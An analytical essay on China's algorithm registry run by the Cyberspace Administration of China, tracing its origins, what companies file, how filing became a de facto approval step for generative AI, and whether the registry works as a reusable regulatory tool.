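# China's algorithm registry as a reusable tool for regulating AI

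## What the algorithm registry is and where it came from

China's algorithm registry (算法备案系统, literally "algorithm filing system") is an online system in which companies file information about certain algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. It opened on 1 March 2022, the day China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. These algorithms choose which videos, articles, products or delivery jobs appear on a person's screen. Members of the public can look up entries in the registry, as China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) noted the month it opened. Under later Chinese rules on other kinds of AI, companies also file in the same system.

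Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks other countries can learn from how China reuses the registry. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes it as a kind of "regulatory scaffolding", a standard disclosure tool that Chinese ministries can write into each new rule and adjust as they go. Sheehan's claim is about this procedure, and he leaves open whether the information companies now disclose is useful to regulators.

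Two other Carnegie texts supply much of the detail. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022), Sheehan and Du used the registry's user manual to work out what companies have to submit. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), Sheehan investigated the registry's history. The 2023 and 2024 papers use a method Sheehan calls reverse engineering, which breaks a finished regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements and traces each one to its origin. Sheehan sorts the influences into four layers: real-world change; the ideology of the Communist Party and its leader, Xi Jinping; public debate among scholars, journalists and companies; and the bureaucracies that write the text.

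Sheehan's method of tracing terms through published texts works best for "algorithmic recommendation", which Sheehan followed back through state media to a campaign in 2016 and 2017 against Toutiao. The founder of this news app from ByteDance, later the creator of TikTok, had said that it needed no editor-in-chief. Published texts show when a term was used, but mostly not why officials took up an idea, because most of the drafting happened in private. Sheehan spoke to some of the advisers involved, but this gap in the evidence still matters for the registry's own origins.

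### Filing and licensing

Chinese authorities collected filings (备案, *beian*) long before they took an interest in algorithms. In the 2024 paper, Sheehan mentions filings for construction projects, published books and the colour of each car. A filing is meant to leave a record with the government, and usually contains a name, an organisation and a few facts about the item being filed. Licensing is legally different because a company may not offer the product until an authority approves it.

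In China, the operator of a commercial website needs a licence, while the operator of a noncommercial one only has to file with the telecommunications authority in its home province. AppInChina's *Administrative Measures for the Filing of Non-Commercial Internet Information Services* (2024) gives the filing rules in English. The CAC set up a registry for blockchain services in 2019. Given this history, Sheehan finds it unsurprising that the CAC later built one for algorithms, but it was not inevitable, because China tends to create a registry only when a new regulation requires one. Mobile apps, for example, had no formal registry until August 2023.

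Chinese lawyers disagree about where algorithm filing belongs in this scheme. Liu Tianlong (2025) reports many disputes over its legal character in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, an article on the difficulties of the filing duty. Liu argues for treating filing as a factual act of administration, which records something but does not itself grant or withhold a right. The dispute matters in practice because regulators now handle filings for generative AI much more like licence applications.

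### The 2022 rules

Four agencies, led by the CAC, issued the rules on recommendation algorithms on 31 December 2021. Most of the text concerns matters other than the registry. Companies must promote "mainstream value orientations", let users switch recommendations off, and protect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns, according to the translation by Stanford's DigiChina project, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The rules cover five types of algorithm: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise recommendations, rank and select items, filter searches, and dispatch work or make similar decisions.

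The filing duty sits in Article 24. It applies to providers whose services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", a trigger that can be called the public-opinion test. Such a provider must file within 10 working days of starting the service, and the article lists what to report:

- the provider's name
- the form of the service and its domain of application
- the type of algorithm
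- a self-assessment report on the algorithm
- the content that the provider intends to make public

The article's list ends with "other such information", which lets the CAC ask for more. A provider must also update the filing within 10 working days of any change in the filed information, and cancel it within 20 working days of closing the service.

The public-opinion test covers much more than political forums. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Guantao, trace its definition to an earlier CAC regulation on security assessments. That regulation lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, live streaming, information sharing and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one). It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or that could mobilise people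 for particular activities. Drawing on their experience, Wang and Yang advise companies to assume that any information service for the general public may fall under the test. The first filings support this advice, since they include a tool that recommends articles on child-rearing and one that predicts when a parcel will arrive.

On paper, the registry requires only a filing. Article 25 gives the authorities 30 working days to deal with a submission. If the materials are complete, they accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry; if not, they refuse it and explain why. Missing materials are the only ground for refusal the article mentions. Article 24 gives companies 10 working days after launch to file, so an algorithm could run for about eight weeks before receiving a number if both the company and the authorities used all their time. The drafters did include a licensing requirement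 elsewhere in the same rules, in Article 13, which obliges any provider that offers online news to obtain a permit.

The penalties are light for large platforms. A company that fails to file gets a warning and an order to correct the failure. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. A company that files false information can lose its filing and faces the same range of fines. Article 28 is probably more important. It empowers the CAC and other agencies to conduct their own security assessments and obliges companies to give them technical and data support, so the filing was never the regulator's only way to learn about an algorithm.

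### One filing, from the public page to the regulator's file

The CAC published the first batch of filings in August 2022. Its list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), has thirty entries. Seventeen are for personalised recommendation, four for search, four for ranking, three for dispatch, and two for generating content. In *China’s first batch of algorithm filings revealed*, the law firm Linklaters counted 24 companies behind the entries, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent.

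Entry seven is the "hot search" algorithm of Weibo, a microblogging platform whose list of trending topics strongly influences what people in China talk about. The CAC's list gives the algorithm's name, its type (ranking and selection), the company that operates it, the products that use it (Weibo's app, website and mini-program) and a filing number. It also describes in one sentence how the algorithm ranks trending content using data on what users search for, discuss and share.

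Each row of the list has a public page, usually just one, with six short answers on matters such as the algorithm's basic principles and operating mechanism. Sheehan and Du found a rough formula on Weibo's page. The algorithm adds up search popularity, discussion popularity and dissemination popularity, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". The page does not explain how Weibo measures these quantities or sets the coefficient. Sheehan and Du reasonably remark that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed the description.

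Some public entries give more detail. The one for Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app for China, lists the signals its model uses, including clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and shares. According to the translation in Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, the entry also describes a mechanism that mixes unfamiliar and random content into each user's feed, so that people don't see only what they already like. A user might learn something from these details, though a rival engineer would learn very little.

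The regulator receives much more information than is made public. What Weibo's operator entered is not public, but the registry's user manual, a PDF that anyone could download from the site, contains screenshots of the form. Pekingnology went through it screen by screen in August 2022. A company first gives its registration number, address, business licence and monthly active users. It then describes the product and its functions, and states whether users must register under their real names and whether the product already has government approval.

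The company next gives the algorithm's type, name, version number, launch date and field of application. It also uploads two documents of up to 20 megabytes each. One is the text it proposes to publish. The other is the security self-assessment, which reports on the algorithm's risks and stays with the regulator. (The Chinese word for "security", 安全, also means "safety".) In 2022, nobody outside the process knew what a self-assessment had to contain. Sheehan thinks the CAC probably modelled it on a 2018 document about security assessments for services that meet the public-opinion test.

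On a further screen, the company enters the algorithm's detailed attributes. It writes a description of up to 200 characters, picks a use from a menu, and answers yes or no to whether the input data include biometric features, such as faces or voices, and whether they include identity information. It also lists the datasets used to train the model, with separate fields for open-source datasets and those it built itself.

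Sheehan and Du read the manual as requiring companies to name every dataset and its source in these fields, and they count this among the most significant disclosures in the registry. Pekingnology describes the fields as optional. If Pekingnology is right, the CAC could use the early registry to ask for information about training data, but companies did not have to provide it. The manual gives only the titles of two more sections, one on the algorithm's strategy and one on its risks and how the company prevents them.

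The procedure is now routine, and local governments explain it to companies. The Guangzhou municipal government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* lists four documents: a signed commitment, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, the self-assessment, and the text for publication. A company can file an algorithm only after its own details pass review. Once the filing is complete, Article 26 of the 2022 rules requires the company to display the filing number prominently in its app or on its website, with a link to the public entry.

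The manual shows no demand for source code. This was unclear when the list came out. In an interview with Fortune for McGregor (2022), *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called the CAC's access to code "a big question mark". *So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have*, from the newsletter Interconnected, took the filings to mean that the CAC had gained access to the algorithms themselves and, through Douyin, effectively to TikTok's. Sheehan and Du concluded four months later that companies did not appear to be handing over either the algorithms or their code. The screenshots support this conclusion, but they do not cover the two sections that appear only as titles, or whatever the authorities may request in a security assessment under Article 28.

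### Why one app can need several filings

Each entry in the registry covers one algorithm, and an app may run many of them. Weibo appears twice in the first batch, once for its hot-search list and once for personalised recommendations. Baidu appears three times, for its ranking of trending topics, its search engine and a system that detects illegal content in users' posts. By 2023, according to Sheehan, some companies had made more than five filings for a single app. One algorithm can also serve several apps. ByteDance's one entry covers the recommendation algorithm behind Douyin, Toutiao and Xigua Video.

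The registry focuses on individual algorithms. A regulator could instead have regulated training data or computing power, or set requirements for what a product does and left the means to the developer. China's rules do some of this too, but Sheehan reads the registry's design as evidence of a belief that effective regulation means understanding individual algorithms and perhaps intervening in them. This approach suited recommendation systems fairly well, because ranking topics and dispatching couriers are separate tasks with separate risks. It adds paperwork, and it suits general-purpose models less well, because a single model writes, translates and answers questions.

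### Where the idea came from

The registry's administrative form clearly derives from earlier filings for websites and blockchains. It is harder to establish who first thought of applying it to algorithms, and almost all the evidence comes from Sheehan's 2024 paper. The earliest public proposal Sheehan found dates from 2016, when the public was furious with Baidu over the death of a Chinese student who had received bogus medical treatment found through an advertisement on its search engine. At a forum on the affair, the legal scholar Liu Deliang called for a registry of algorithms that would include Baidu's. Liu argued that without one, neither regulators nor the public could tell whether Baidu had tampered with its search results for money. Liu was still campaigning in 2019, by then for mandatory public disclosure of companies' algorithms. The proposal closely resembles the later registry,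 but Sheehan does not show that the CAC's drafters drew on it.

The other possible source is New York City's directory of algorithms. While the CAC was consulting experts on the 2022 rules, one of them pointed to the directory, which was then new and had been created after the mayor ordered city agencies to disclose the algorithms they used in making decisions. Like the public pages of the Chinese registry, its entries briefly describe what an algorithm is for, how it works and sometimes what data trained it. One entry describes a model for assessing teachers, which compares their students' results with those predicted from factors such as poverty, disability and earlier achievement. Sheehan does not claim that the example influenced anyone. If it did, the drafters reversed who discloses information to whom, because New York's directory covers only algorithms used by public agencies and lets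 citizens see something of how their government makes decisions, whereas China's registry covers private companies' algorithms and gives most of the information to the state.

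## How filing became an approval step for generative AI

Many English-language writers translate 备案, the filing described above, as "registration" and frame the argument over China's generative AI rules as a choice between registration and licensing.

Under a registration system, unlike a licensing system, a service may run before the authority responds, and the authority can refuse a filing only if the paperwork is incomplete. Filing under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms is registration by both criteria. For generative AI, the legal text and the CAC's practice lead to different classifications.

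### What the legal text requires

Chinese regulators first extended the filing duty through the deep synthesis rules, which took effect on 10 January 2023. Deep synthesis means using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, audio or video. The rules kept the public-opinion test and the filing procedure, but they added a second kind of company that has to file: the "technical supporter", which supplies the technology behind a service. According to Sheehan, the CAC then set up a separate filing process for technical supporters in the registry. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the example of Baidu, which filed its ERNIE model once as a service provider, for its consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter, for the products it sells to businesses. (Bit Wise is a pseudonym.)

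The definition of deep synthesis was already broad enough to cover ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five days after the Chinese agencies signed the deep synthesis rules. Regulators still decided they needed new rules. The CAC published a draft in April 2023, and in July it issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other agencies. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes how public consultation narrowed the draft considerably. The final measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, and they omit the draft's duty to fine-tune a model within three months of discovering unlawful content.

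Article 17 of the measures requires a provider that meets the public-opinion test to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to file its algorithm under the 2022 procedure. The article doesn't move the filing to before launch or add any ground for refusal, so the filing it requires is still registration.

The security assessment is harder to classify. Article 27 of the 2022 rules had also required one, and Article 17 does not specify who judges the result or whether the service has to wait for it. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, reads the assessment as a duty companies must meet before launch, and therefore calls it a licensing requirement, the first in the world for such services. That fairly describes what the CAC later did, but it goes further than the wording of Article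 17.

### What the CAC does in practice

In 2023 the CAC began to withhold formal acceptance of filings until it was satisfied that a model was safe. Sheehan describes this as initially an informal back-and-forth between companies and regulators, with no published tests. Companies evidently waited for clearance, which eleven of them, including Baidu, SenseTime and Baichuan, received on 31 August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect. According to Zhang, more than 40 models and applications had been cleared by January 2024. Shortly before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store on official orders.

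The CAC kept the original algorithm filing and added a second filing for generative AI, also known as large model filing. Chinese lawyers call this a "dual filing system" (双备案制). A legal guide, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), still describes dual filing for generative products, while AI products without generative functions need only the algorithm filing.

Bit Wise reconstructed the steps from official documents and interviews with lawyers. A company normally begins with the algorithm filing in the online registry, which is largely a formality. If its product is a chatbot, an image generator or another generative service open to the public, the generative AI filing comes next. The company submits five documents:

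- a security self-assessment
- the model's service agreement
- the rules for labelling its training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- the set of questions used to test the model

The company also opens test accounts for the provincial office of the CAC so officials can question the model before its public release. Some lawyers said the CAC had handed this work to outside agencies, though Bit Wise could not find out which ones. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company fine-tunes the model and the testing starts again, for several rounds if necessary. All the lawyers expected the content of the answers to matter most.

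Once the CAC is satisfied, the provincial office announces the filing, and the national CAC adds it to a list separate from the algorithm registry. The service must then display the model's name and filing number, either prominently or on its product page, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice published on 20 November. Regulators seem to stay in touch with companies after launch, much as they do with other online platforms. But they probably don't repeat the whole procedure for each new version of a model, because the November notice lists only one change to an existing filing in two months, and developers update their models far more often than that.

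The legal basis for this procedure is weak. In *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis*, Pi, Li and Singh (2026) compared the Chinese system with a British register of algorithms used in government. They found no explicit legal basis for the Chinese mixture of online submission, meetings with local officials and testing. The 2022 procedure, to which Article 17 refers, makes no provision for retraining a model until officials accept its answers. The CAC could perhaps rely on the security assessment instead, but Article 17 doesn't mention testing by officials either.

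Companies have good reason to comply anyway. According to Pi and colleagues, not filing can lead to a blocked launch, a forced takedown, fines and, in extreme cases, criminal liability for the people responsible. Some app stores now ask for an algorithm filing number before they list an app. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases* (2025) records ten enforcement cases that the CAC published in September 2025, including one on the duty to assess deep synthesis services. Chambers warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, particularly those with many users or illegal content. The warning implies that some smaller services run without a filing until somebody notices them.

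In practice, a public-facing generative service is supposed to wait for approval before it launches, and the CAC can hold it back because of what the model writes. The generative AI filing is therefore a licence in effect, although the law still calls it a filing.

### The pass marks

The testing became less informal once China's standards bodies wrote down what a model should achieve. Sheehan's 2024 paper gives the figures from an October 2023 draft. Objectionable content had to make up less than 4 per cent of each training dataset, and more than 90 per cent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable.

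TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the final version in February 2024. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) requires a company to assess each source of training data before collecting from it and to check the data again afterwards. The company may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It then assesses its model and submits the assessment report when it files. A full national standard replaced this document as the main benchmark on 1 November 2025. That standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, keeps the 5 per cent limit and requires at least 90 per cent of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks.

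So the 90 per cent figure survived, while the limit for a data source is 5 per cent. Sheehan's 4 per cent seems to survive as well, but as the pass mark for a different check, on samples of the training data. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor and therefore a weaker source than the standards themselves, lists these further marks:

- At least 96 per cent of the training data sampled by hand must be acceptable, and 98 per cent of the data sampled by technical means.
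- The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions that it ought to refuse.
- It may refuse at most 5 per cent of the questions that it ought to answer.

Without the last of these, a company could pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether. The 2025 standard has the same aim. It requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others.

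Some of the 31 risks would be familiar to regulators elsewhere, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. Others concern political content, and the 2024 document gives guidance on questions about China's political system and history. A general clause in the document also directs companies to watch for AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these risks.

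It is unclear how strictly officials apply any of these numbers. The marks apply to the company's own assessment, and the CAC has not published the questions its testers ask. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify submissions or whether they have the capacity to do it properly. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated both documents, doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

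### The disagreement between Sheehan and Zhang

Bit Wise presented Sheehan and Angela Huyue Zhang as reaching essentially opposite conclusions. Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat filing more like licensing. Zhang wrote that many AI companies were now "merely required to register" their security assessments with local offices of the CAC, and no longer had to get a licence before launch.

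The two scholars disagree less than these passages suggest. Zhang's paper repeatedly describes the 2023 measures as a licensing requirement, and its claim about mere registration refers to a relaxation that began in late 2023. Both accept that the CAC was running something like a licensing system in the summer and autumn of 2023. They disagree about whether it still applied to most companies a few months later.

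Zhang's evidence on that narrower point is thin. It consists of interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023, and the paper does not give the number of companies or the kinds of product they offered. The finding fits Zhang's broader argument that China regulates AI leniently to help its companies compete, but it could hold for only some products.

Between April and June 2024, months after the relaxation that Zhang reported, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The lawyers said that the authorities repeatedly tested models. This is fairly strong evidence that the approval step was still in place for public-facing generative AI.

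Bit Wise doesn't name the lawyers it interviewed or give their number, and it reports no interviews with officials. Its sources disagreed about whether the company or the CAC starts the second procedure, and about whether provincial offices test models themselves or just forward the documents to Beijing. The process was changing so fast that one company's experience might not match another's three months later. Sheehan commented on a draft, so the article is not a wholly independent check on Sheehan's view. Pi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026, classifying the Chinese system as pre-market approval, but they worked from published rules and guidance and did not observe the process.

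Sheehan's description therefore fits the models the public uses directly. Zhang may well have been right that many other companies faced a lighter process. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and considering keeping the thorough procedure for a smaller group of high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models and reduce its cost to companies.

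### Local registration and the number of filings

The CAC has since added a simpler route, local registration (登记), for apps and functions that directly call a model, for instance through an API, when the model's developer has already completed a generative AI filing. The app's developer registers it with the local CAC office instead of going through the full procedure, so officials don't have to test the same model again for every app built on it. What Zhang heard about in December 2023 may have been an early form of this route.

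According to Tech Jacks Solutions, local registration takes two to three months, compared with three to six for a generative AI filing, and the developer does not need its own keyword list. Pi and colleagues describe registration as mainly record-keeping, without prior approval of the substance. It may still delay a launch. The CAC's November notice calls the number that an app can display a 上线编号, literally a "go-live number". Registration also depends on filing, because the 2024 document required anyone building a service on another company's model to choose one that had been through filing. A Chinese developer therefore could not avoid the test by building a public chatbot on an unfiled foreign model.

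The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had recorded 190 completed generative AI filings by August 2024. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC. In 2025 companies completed more full filings than local registrations, 446 against 330. In the first ten months of 2026 they completed slightly more local registrations than full filings, 520 against 497, which raised the total number of local registrations from 435 to 955. September and October alone accounted for 224 of those local registrations and 133 of the full filings.

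The pass rate can't be calculated from this, because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said that a company cannot really fail, because it adjusts the model and tries again, and some may repeat this for a long time. Companies that give up never appear in the figures. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, of which about 45 per cent had completed a filing, but 60 came from academic institutions that may never have meant to offer them to the public. The rise from 190 filings to 1,245 shows that the approval step has not kept generative AI off the Chinese market. The rise is equally consistent with a demanding test that most companies eventually pass and an easy one that delays almost nobody.

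## Whether the registry is a reusable tool

Sheehan's argument about the registry is part of a wider account of how China makes rules. Sheehan calls the Chinese approach vertical because each rule covers one group of applications, such as recommendation feeds or deepfakes, whereas a horizontal law, such as the European Union's AI Act, tries to cover them all. The approach is also iterative, in that when officials find a rule inadequate, they issue another to fill the gaps. A government that works this way writes many rules, and without a standard disclosure procedure it would have to invent one each time.

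Sheehan does not number the premises, but there are four:

1. A rule's structure is separable from its content, so people who reject what the rule demands can still learn from how it works.
2. Later rules can cite a standard filing, and officials can refine it as they go.
3. Regulators learn about the technology by running the system.
4. Each later rule is therefore easier to build.

Sheehan's caveat that the information companies disclose "may or may not prove to be useful to regulators" makes the argument rather easy to satisfy. A form that every new rule required companies to fill in would still count as reusable even if nobody learned anything from it. Only the premise about learning requires informative filings, and even there the meetings between officials and companies may matter more than the documents.

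### How far structure separates from content

China has used the same filing for rules with very different aims. The 2022 rules protect couriers' pay, the deep synthesis rules grew out of worries about deepfakes, and rules issued in 2026 are meant to stop companion chatbots from making people emotionally dependent. The filing varies mostly in its self-assessment. Pi and colleagues found that the CAC has a separate template for each category of algorithm. Companies with recommendation and ranking systems must focus on bias, manipulation and users' autonomy, while those with generative systems must focus on national security, misinformation and harmful output.

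The public-opinion test is harder to separate from what the Chinese government wants, because it selects services for their influence on what people say and do together, which is the CAC's main concern. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who analysed more than 6,000 filings, points out in *China's AI Landscape* that AI used only inside a company, military research and overseas operations all fall outside the system. A company could therefore train a very capable model and use it in-house without filing anything. A government that worried mainly about cyberattacks or biological weapons could borrow the registry's form and numbering, but it would have to write its own rule for who must file, and different companies would file as a result.

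### The later rules that used filing

Regulators have used filing for each new kind of public-facing AI in the table, though not always the same filing.

| Rule or category | Start | Basis for filing | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Article 24 creates the duty | Algorithm filing |
| Deep synthesis | January 2023 | Article 19 cites the 2022 procedure | Algorithm filing |
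| Generative AI | August 2023 | Article 17 cites the 2022 procedure | Algorithm filing, plus the generative AI filing in practice |
| Labelling of AI content | September 2025 | Providers add material on labels to filings they already make | Algorithm filing |
| Human-like interactive AI | July 2026 | Article 26 cites the 2022 procedure | Algorithm filing; the generative AI filing can apply too |
| On-phone AI | First filings July 2026 | No rule of its own; the 2023 measures apply | Generative AI filing |

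The deep synthesis rules are weaker evidence for Sheehan's view than they seem. The CAC published a draft of them in January 2022, four weeks after it signed the recommendation rules, and according to Sheehan's 2024 paper the two had developed in parallel. The recommendation rules also covered generative algorithms from the start, so the drafters probably had the second set of rules in mind when they designed the registry for the first. Generative AI is a better test, because nobody writing in 2021 could have planned for ChatGPT. The 2023 measures still cited the old procedure, as Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan of the law firm Han Kun explained in August 2023 in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*.

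The labelling rules reuse the registry with little extra paperwork. Providers have to mark AI-generated content both visibly and in the file's metadata, according to another Han Kun guide, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026). The rules require a provider to submit material about its labels when it completes an algorithm filing or a security assessment, and they create no separate filing.

In April 2026, five agencies issued measures on human-like interactive AI, meaning services that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Article 26, in the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), requires providers to make, update and cancel filings under the 2022 rules, and adds a yearly check of the filed materials by the authorities. It doesn't repeat the public-opinion test, so either every provider has to file or the test still applies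 through the reference to the 2022 rules. This probably makes little difference, since a companion chatbot for the general public would be likely to meet the test anyway.

Under Article 22, providers of these services must also send a security assessment to the provincial office of the CAC when they launch, when new technology changes the service substantially, and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The CAC's November notice includes one human-like service among the generative AI filings completed in September and October, so at least one provider also went through that stricter procedure.

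Regulators applied the 2023 measures to AI that runs on phones, without writing a new rule. On 15 July 2026 the CAC announced the first seven filings for such services under those measures, covering Apple, Samsung, Huawei, Vivo, Oppo, Xiaomi and ZTE, according to Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) describes the step as the removal of a key regulatory hurdle. Three more services followed in September, according to Yicai's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026). The deep synthesis rules might not have covered on-device AI, because they applied only to services provided through the internet. Sheehan lists this gap for offline AI among the reasons officials wanted a new rule in 2023.

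### What exactly regulators reused

A serious objection is that refining the registry was not enough for generative AI. Sheehan described a tool that officials could refine as needed, but the CAC had to add the second filing. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, a 2025 analysis of the filings, describes an older and a newer registration system running in parallel. On this view, regulators kept the legal trigger and the habit of filing for generative AI, but whether a chatbot may launch depends on testing outside the original database.

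The objection is largely right about where the control lies, but the database is still in use. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries by November 2025, about 87 per cent of them for generative AI, although the system was set up for recommendation algorithms. The 2026 measures on human-like AI direct companies to the same system, and regulators have begun to reuse the second procedure for on-phone AI. Sheehan is therefore still right that a government can build a procedure once and apply it to later technologies, but the narrower idea that one database would be enough for all of them is wrong.

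Another limit, which has had less attention, is that the CAC receives the filings in every row of the table, although Sheehan wrote that ministries could put the registry into future rules. When China introduced rules on the ethics review of AI research in March 2026, institutions had to register their ethics committees on a separate national platform. That system reuses the CAC's filings in a different way, as a credential. Xie, Ren and Zhou explain that three kinds of high-risk AI work need a further review by experts, but that a service can skip it if it has already completed a filing or registration that included an ethics review.

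### What regulators learned

The first meetings between CAC officials and companies about their submissions, in 2022, apparently went badly. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance's employees "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to explain their algorithms at one of them. Sheehan considers such meetings awkward but probably necessary, because officials learn what they don't know and whom they need to hire. Sheehan and Du compare the registry with China's early attempts to control the internet and social media, which outsiders thought clumsy and futile until the government had learned enough to tighten them.

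By 2026 the paperwork was far more specific. The CAC had self-assessment templates for seven categories of algorithm. Two of these were for generative AI, one for companies that serve the public directly and one for companies that supply the technology to other businesses. Pi and colleagues think these requirements show a sophisticated understanding of the different algorithms.

Someone in the system clearly learned a good deal between the meeting and the templates. It is less clear that the officials who read the filings did, or that they learned it from the registry. The CAC works closely with technical experts at a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and specialists there or elsewhere could have drafted the templates. Chinese officials would also have learned about large models after 2022 without the registry, as officials did everywhere.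 The most direct evidence would be a record of officials catching errors in submissions, which outsiders can't observe.

The entries also go out of date. Qian found that only a few developers refiled after updating their models, and that DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two quite different models, share a single entry for "DeepSeek". A regulator who relied on the registry would know that the company had a model but would know little about the current one.

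### Whether later rules became easier to write

The timing seems at first to support Sheehan. More than four years passed between the campaign against ByteDance's news app and the signing of the recommendation rules at the end of 2021. The generative AI measures came out a little over seven months after ChatGPT's release.

The comparison is poor, however, because ChatGPT made new rules urgent. Chinese companies were rushing to build competitors, and officials wanted rules in place before the public had the products. Governments can write rules quickly under such pressure with or without a registry. The drafters could also start from the deep synthesis rules, which covered almost the same applications, and this probably saved them more work than the filing clause did. The four years before the recommendation rules included long arguments about delivery workers, pricing and monopolies that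 had nothing to do with disclosure.

A fairer comparison is the time from published draft to signature, because officials have already decided to regulate when they publish a draft. The recommendation rules, which created the registry, took four months. The deep synthesis rules, the first to reuse it, took ten. The generative AI measures took three, and the measures on human-like AI took about three and a half. Four cases with no steady trend can't show that the registry speeds up lawmaking.

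Reusing the registry plausibly saves administrative work after a rule is signed. The CAC did not have to build a new website, verify companies' identities again or explain to the large platforms what a filing was. It lost part of this saving for generative AI when it set up the second procedure. However, Sheehan notes that successive, overlapping rules can confuse companies trying to comply, and that Chinese regulators accept this in order to keep up with the technology.

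### Uses beyond the rules

People outside the CAC have found uses for the registry that its founding rules never mention, such as mapping the industry. The CAC publishes completed filings in batches, as Word documents, and researchers have combined them into datasets. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities, 76 per cent of which had only one entry. Tencent led with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23. Trivium China, which counted generative tools in both systems up to April 2025 and grouped subsidiaries with their parent companies, put Alibaba first with 66. Alibaba isn't among the top five in the count by Pi and colleagues. Anyone using the registry to rank companies has to decide first whether to count subsidiaries separately or with their parents.

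Researchers have used these datasets to answer questions that would be hard to study in most countries. Trivium estimated that about 22 per cent of the registered generative tools belonged to organisations with ties to the state. Qian found that private companies dominated development and that five provinces accounted for more than 80 per cent of the models developed or deployed. But the number of filings is a bad measure of innovation. Trivium counted three filings by DeepSeek and 37 by NetEase, which is better known for games.

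Local governments have made the count even less reliable by paying for filings. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. Qian reports that Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. A reward that size is reason enough for a small company to file. Qian suspects that some entries come from companies moving to wherever the subsidy is highest, and warns against treating the totals as a measure of progress.

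App stores were already demanding filing numbers, and this has since become partly a legal duty. Article 25 of the 2026 measures on human-like AI requires every app store to check whether apps offering such AI have completed their security assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

### The national AI law

In 2023 Sheehan thought the separate rules would probably lead to a broader AI law, which he called a "capstone," in the years ahead. The State Council, China's cabinet, had announced that June that it would begin preparing a draft AI law for the national legislature, and Chinese scholars expected the law to build on the existing regulations. By early 2024 Sheehan was more cautious, writing that China was debating whether to have such a law.

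China has not yet passed a law devoted to AI. In January 2026, Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei of Han Kun observed in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (2026) that, without such a law, the drafters of the proposed measures for human-like AI had to base them on laws about other subjects, such as cybersecurity and personal information. In July, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was calling for faster work on the law, according to that month's issue of the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The CAC's notice of November 2026 still cites the interim measures of 2023 as its authority.

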